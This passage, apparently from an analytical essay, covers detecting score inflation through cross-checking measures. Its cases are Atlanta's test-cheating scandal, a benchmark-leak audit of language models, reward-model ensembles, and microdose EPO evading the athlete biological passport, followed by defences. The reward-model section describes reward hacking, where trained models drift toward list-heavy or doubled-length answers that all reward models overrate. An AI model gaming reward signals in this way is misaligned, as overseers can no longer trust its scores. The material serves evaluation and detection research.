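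### Atlanta, 2009 to 2015

The Atlanta scandal began with score gains that looked too large. Fifth-graders could retake Georgia's state test, the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT), in summer. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) identified six schools where mathematics scores had risen by 41.2 to 75.7 points between spring and summer 2008, compared with an average school gain of 16.4. Two of the six, Deerwood Academy and Adamsville Elementary, were in Atlanta. In October 2009 the city's main newspaper also reported extraordinary one-year rises and falls in scores.

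The state then had its testing contractor count the answers erased and changed from wrong to right on the spring 2009 test, for each class and subject. The contractor flagged classes more than three standard deviations above the state average. *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by the governor's special investigators Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, reports that more than a fifth of classes were flagged at 52 of 90 schools in Atlanta, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state.

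The 2011 Atlanta report describes three standard deviations as almost impossible to reach by chance, and puts the odds at 1 in 370. This is overstated, because a state with thousands of classes would have quite a few that far out by chance. There was much stronger evidence in Atlanta, where many classes were 20 to 50 standard deviations above average and the flagged classes clustered in particular schools.

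The investigators concluded that educators had cheated at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 people, and 82 confessed. Because they had chosen schools with suspicious erasures, that share isn't the rate for the whole district, but the district's rate would be about half even if every other school was honest. Deerwood and Adamsville both had suspicious retest gains in 2008, but when investigators looked at the 2009 test, they named four educators at Deerwood and none at Adamsville.

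Parks Middle School had the highest share of flagged classes in Georgia, 89.5 percent. Wilson and colleagues say the cheating there began in 2006, the first year of testing under a new principal. The table shows how many eighth-graders met the state standard before and after.

| Subject | 2005 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 50% | 81% |
| English/language arts | 54% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 86% |

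The scores look more even after the cheating than before it. In 2005 mathematics trailed reading by 26 points, and in 2006 it was 5 points ahead. Pass marks differ between subjects, so these gaps are only a rough guide, but someone searching for schools with one odd subject would have been more likely to pick Parks in 2005 than in 2006. The cheating showed in the change over time, because a rise of 62 points in a year is hard to believe, even allowing for different children being tested each year.

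The cheating covered several subjects because adding one took little extra work. A teacher had a key to the room where the school kept the tests, and a group of staff changed answers during the week of testing. Georgia tested a different subject each day, so another subject meant another session in the same room. Of the 19 teachers at Parks whose classes the erasure analysis flagged, 18 had flags in more than one subject. This is an extreme version of the pattern found in Chicago, where suspicious classes tended to be suspicious in several subjects.

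The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that bonuses depended on targets the district set. That was reason enough to inflate every score that counted, so the inflation probably wasn't an attempt to defeat comparisons between subjects.

Erasure counts gave investigators evidence that didn't depend on comparing one score with another, but they miss cheating that leaves no erasures. In 2010, after press attention and visits by state representatives to some schools, the share of flagged classes at Parks fell from 89.5 to 4 percent, yet the investigators concluded that staff at Parks had cheated that year too. Teachers at other schools had given away answers by pointing to them or through their tone of voice.

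A separate commission, using a different standard, had found widespread cheating at only 12 schools, compared with the 43 that the state considered most suspicious, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The same 12 schools were worst in both analyses, so the dispute was about where to set the threshold.

Drawing a useful comparison is particularly hard when many schools cheat. Suppose half of a district's classes are 12 standard deviations above the state average in erasures, roughly the average at Parks, and the rest are at the state average. The classes with altered answers would be only about one standard deviation above average if they were compared with the district, using its own average and standard deviation, instead of the state.

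In April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the 12 educators who stood trial of racketeering.

### What Atlanta's NAEP scores showed

The district's former superintendent, Beverly Hall, said that NAEP results proved its pupils had made real progress. Outside staff run that federal test, so the method used to inflate the CRCT scores should not have affected it. Federal officials saw no evidence that it had, according to Fox News' *Urban school students do better in reading, math*. But Samuels (2011) notes in *U.S. Ed. Department Revisits Atlanta NAEP Scores* that a former governor hinted that it had.

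Atlanta's eighth-graders gained 17 points in reading since 2002 and 22 in mathematics since 2003, according to the district's own summary in Rough Draft Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools report large gains on national assessment* (2011). Education Next's *Campbell’s Law, Cheating, and Atlanta’s NAEP Score Gains* notes that the reading gain tied for the largest of any district. PolitiFact was less impressed, because Atlanta's eighth-grade mathematics scores in 2009 were still below those of all but three of the other large districts tested, and an education professor had found that progress was slowing.

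Both sides can be right, since a district can improve quickly from a very low start. The timing also favours a real improvement. Robelen (2011), in *Urban Districts Post Gains in NAEP Math*, lists Atlanta among the districts whose mathematics scores grew between 2009 and 2011, as suspicious erasures on the state test fell sharply. But NAEP doesn't follow individual children, so a change in who lived in the city could explain part of the rise.

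Atlanta's NAEP scores really were rising, which made its rising CRCT scores seem more believable, but the CRCT scores were still false. NAEP gives no results for single schools, so it couldn't show that anything was wrong at Parks.

### Benchmarks that leaked together

A language model's scores on several benchmarks can all be inflated if questions from those benchmarks end up in its training data. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported an audit of four base models, including Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Base models have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text.

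The auditors gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Sometimes the model then wrote out other questions from the same test. The auditors counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, and none of these had appeared in the prompt. By this strict rule, 96 percent of HumanEval (programming), 85 percent of OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 80 percent of GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE.

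ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four models. When the auditors counted every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. This method overstates the loss if the model could have solved some of the leaked items by itself, and there are signs that it could. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's score | With leaked items counted as wrong | Score on items with no detected leak | Other three models' scores |
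| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (only 6 items) | 76–99 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 88–96 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 72–85 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 48–51 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE answered about 86 percent of the apparently clean questions correctly, so an adjusted score of 17 percent is a very poor measure of its arithmetic. The clearest false advantage was on GPQA, where ERNIE got 76 percent of the leaked questions right but only 50 percent of the rest, about what the other models scored on the whole test.

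If ERNIE would have done as well on the leaked items, had they not leaked, as it did on the others, its average over all 20 benchmarks would be about 84, still the highest of the four models. That estimate is probably too high, because a model can have memorised an item without reproducing it in the audit. The leaks therefore added between about 1 and 16.6 points to the average, and ERNIE ranks first if the true figure is near the low end and last if it is near the high end.

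The 16.6 points also include 0.6 for WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences. A model that has seen one sentence can often write the other, so the auditors say these matches aren't evidence of a leak. The two cleanest models lost far fewer points, and WinoGrande accounts for over a third of those losses.

An investigator comparing ERNIE's scores with each other would have found little to question. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K test different skills, which normally makes them useful companions for one another, but all three had leaked. ERNIE also had the highest score on MATH-500, HellaSwag and PIQA, where the auditors detected no leaks, so it may be a strong model that had also seen many of the answers. Comparing the scores couldn't show whether they reflected ability or leaked questions, and the auditors could detect the leaks only because the model wrote the questions out. The audit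 also doesn't show whether anyone put the questions in the training data on purpose.

### Reward models with the same blind spots

Developers sometimes train a language model against several reward models instead of one, hoping that if one overrates an answer, the others won't. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* on three tasks: summarising online posts, summarising news accurately and answering as a helpful assistant.

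They trained a network from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values and the sample of text. They then trained each network as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers.

The reward models' scores diverged once one of the models was used to choose the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt, selected the one that one reward model scored highest, and scored it with the others. Reward models from a different initial training run gave the selected answers significantly lower scores. Those from the same initial run gave higher scores than these because they shared more of the selecting model's errors. The trade-off between close and distant companions therefore appears even when the models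 differ only in random seed.

Choosing among many summaries worked better with five reward models combined than with one. A separate judge preferred the chosen summary to one from the original model 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared an initial run, and 90 percent with five from separate runs.

But in every group, all the reward models shared some errors. In the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After training against the combined reward, about half of the model's answers were lists. In one summarising task, summaries doubled in length. The reward models all gave these outputs high scores, so comparing their scores would have shown no gap.

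Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared, averaging five models reduces it to 0.6, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 0.5. The disagreement between the models reflects only the half they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from anything in the preference data, and that the reward models all make similar errors on those answers.

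The outside judge can have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues used two models as judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that hadn't seen the data. They found more reward hacking with the general model.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later attempts to make such groups cheaper or more varied. One gives several reward models a single shared network with separate output layers, and another averages the internal values of reward models trained under different conditions. Sharing a network saves money but gives up the separate initial training that worked best in the 2023 experiments. According to the review, a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases, however well it is trained.

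### The athlete biological passport

Doping in sport provides a controlled example of gaming too small to be flagged. The athlete biological passport tracks an athlete's blood values over time to detect it, including doping with EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cell production. The companion scores are mostly the athlete's own earlier results.

The passport's software starts from population averages and adapts to each athlete. In one worked example, it predicts a first haemoglobin reading of 148 grams per litre, with an accepted range of 124 to 172. After a reading of 134, it predicts 139 for the next, with a range of 121 to 156. The narrower range makes unusual changes easier to see, as a more closely related companion measure does for a school.

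Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, gave low doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks to ten healthy men who trained regularly. The total amount of haemoglobin in their blood rose by about 10 percent on average. The passport software flagged none of them during treatment, although it had flagged one man before he received any EPO.

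The study had no untreated group, so training or chance could have contributed to the rise. The paper's test of group averages didn't find the rise statistically significant, but that test seems too conservative. The nine men's individual increases averaged 10.5 percent with a standard deviation of 6.5, which puts the average nearly five standard errors above zero. A more serious limitation, which *Altitude and Erythropoietin* points out, is that the researchers took no samples after treatment ended, when blood values might have revealed it.

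The passport does better in other conditions. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports that it identified 91.3 percent of treated subjects, but warns that lower doses could reduce this. Other researchers have looked for new companion measures. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* reports nine genes whose activity changed during and after low-dose treatment in 14 trained subjects. One of the nine also changed immediately after exercise, so even a new marker can change for innocent reasons.

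### Defences

The table compares four ways to keep companion scores honest.

| Defence | Against deliberate evasion | Against accidental spread | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the companions secret | Good until the secret gets out | None | Others can't check or contest the result |
| Rotate the companions | Good if the next one is hard to guess | Some, if the new one is outside the exploit's reach | The normal relation has to be estimated again each time |
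| Use a separate source | Good | Good | A weaker correlation, so honest gaps are larger |
| Retest | Good if outsiders run it | Good with new questions | Money, time and disruption |

Keeping the choice of companion measures secret means gamers have to inflate more scores than officials will check. Suppose there are ten possible companions and officials pick three at random. The chance that all three are inflated is 1 in 12 if someone has inflated five of the ten, and 70 percent if they have inflated nine. Secrecy doesn't help if a single exploit inflates all ten, so it would have been little use at Parks, where staff could reach every answer sheet.

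It is also less fair, because a school can't easily answer an accusation based on a comparison it isn't allowed to see. Publishing the rules is fairer, but people who know the limits can cheat on a smaller scale to stay under them. After the scandal, Atlanta planned "trigger points" that would start an investigation when a school's scores rose more than expected, as Education Week reported. Georgia's erasure screen also used fixed limits. In the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Spring 2015 Georgia Milestones EOG/EOC Erasure Analysis Desktop Audit Results*, the state looked further at schools where at least 5 percent of classrooms were four standard deviations out, or one classroom was seven out. Such limits still cap what cheaters can gain, just as the invented school could safely add only 1.2 standard deviations.

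Rotating the companion measures avoids relying on one secret measure for years. But each new measure has no history, so investigators need a new reference group before they can interpret a gap between scores.

When nobody knows which measures an exploit affects, the most useful defence is a companion measure from a separate source. Measures with different names or subjects can still share a source, since two benchmarks can leak through the same collection of text, and reward models from the same training run can repeat its errors. A separate companion gives a weaker prediction, as any distant companion does.

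A retest provides a new score to use in place of the doubtful companion measures, but that score is only as trustworthy as the people who control the retest. In Georgia, the suspicious gains of 2008 appeared on the summer retest itself. Chicago's retest was more trustworthy because specially trained staff guarded the answer sheets.

Officials can't retest everyone every year, but random retests could deter cheating even where the scores look normal. If a cheat would lose nine times as much by getting caught as they would gain by succeeding, retesting one class in ten reduces the expected gain to zero, provided a retest always exposes a false score. In practice, officials would need to retest more classes to have the same effect, because some false scores would survive a retest and officials often can't prove who altered the answers.
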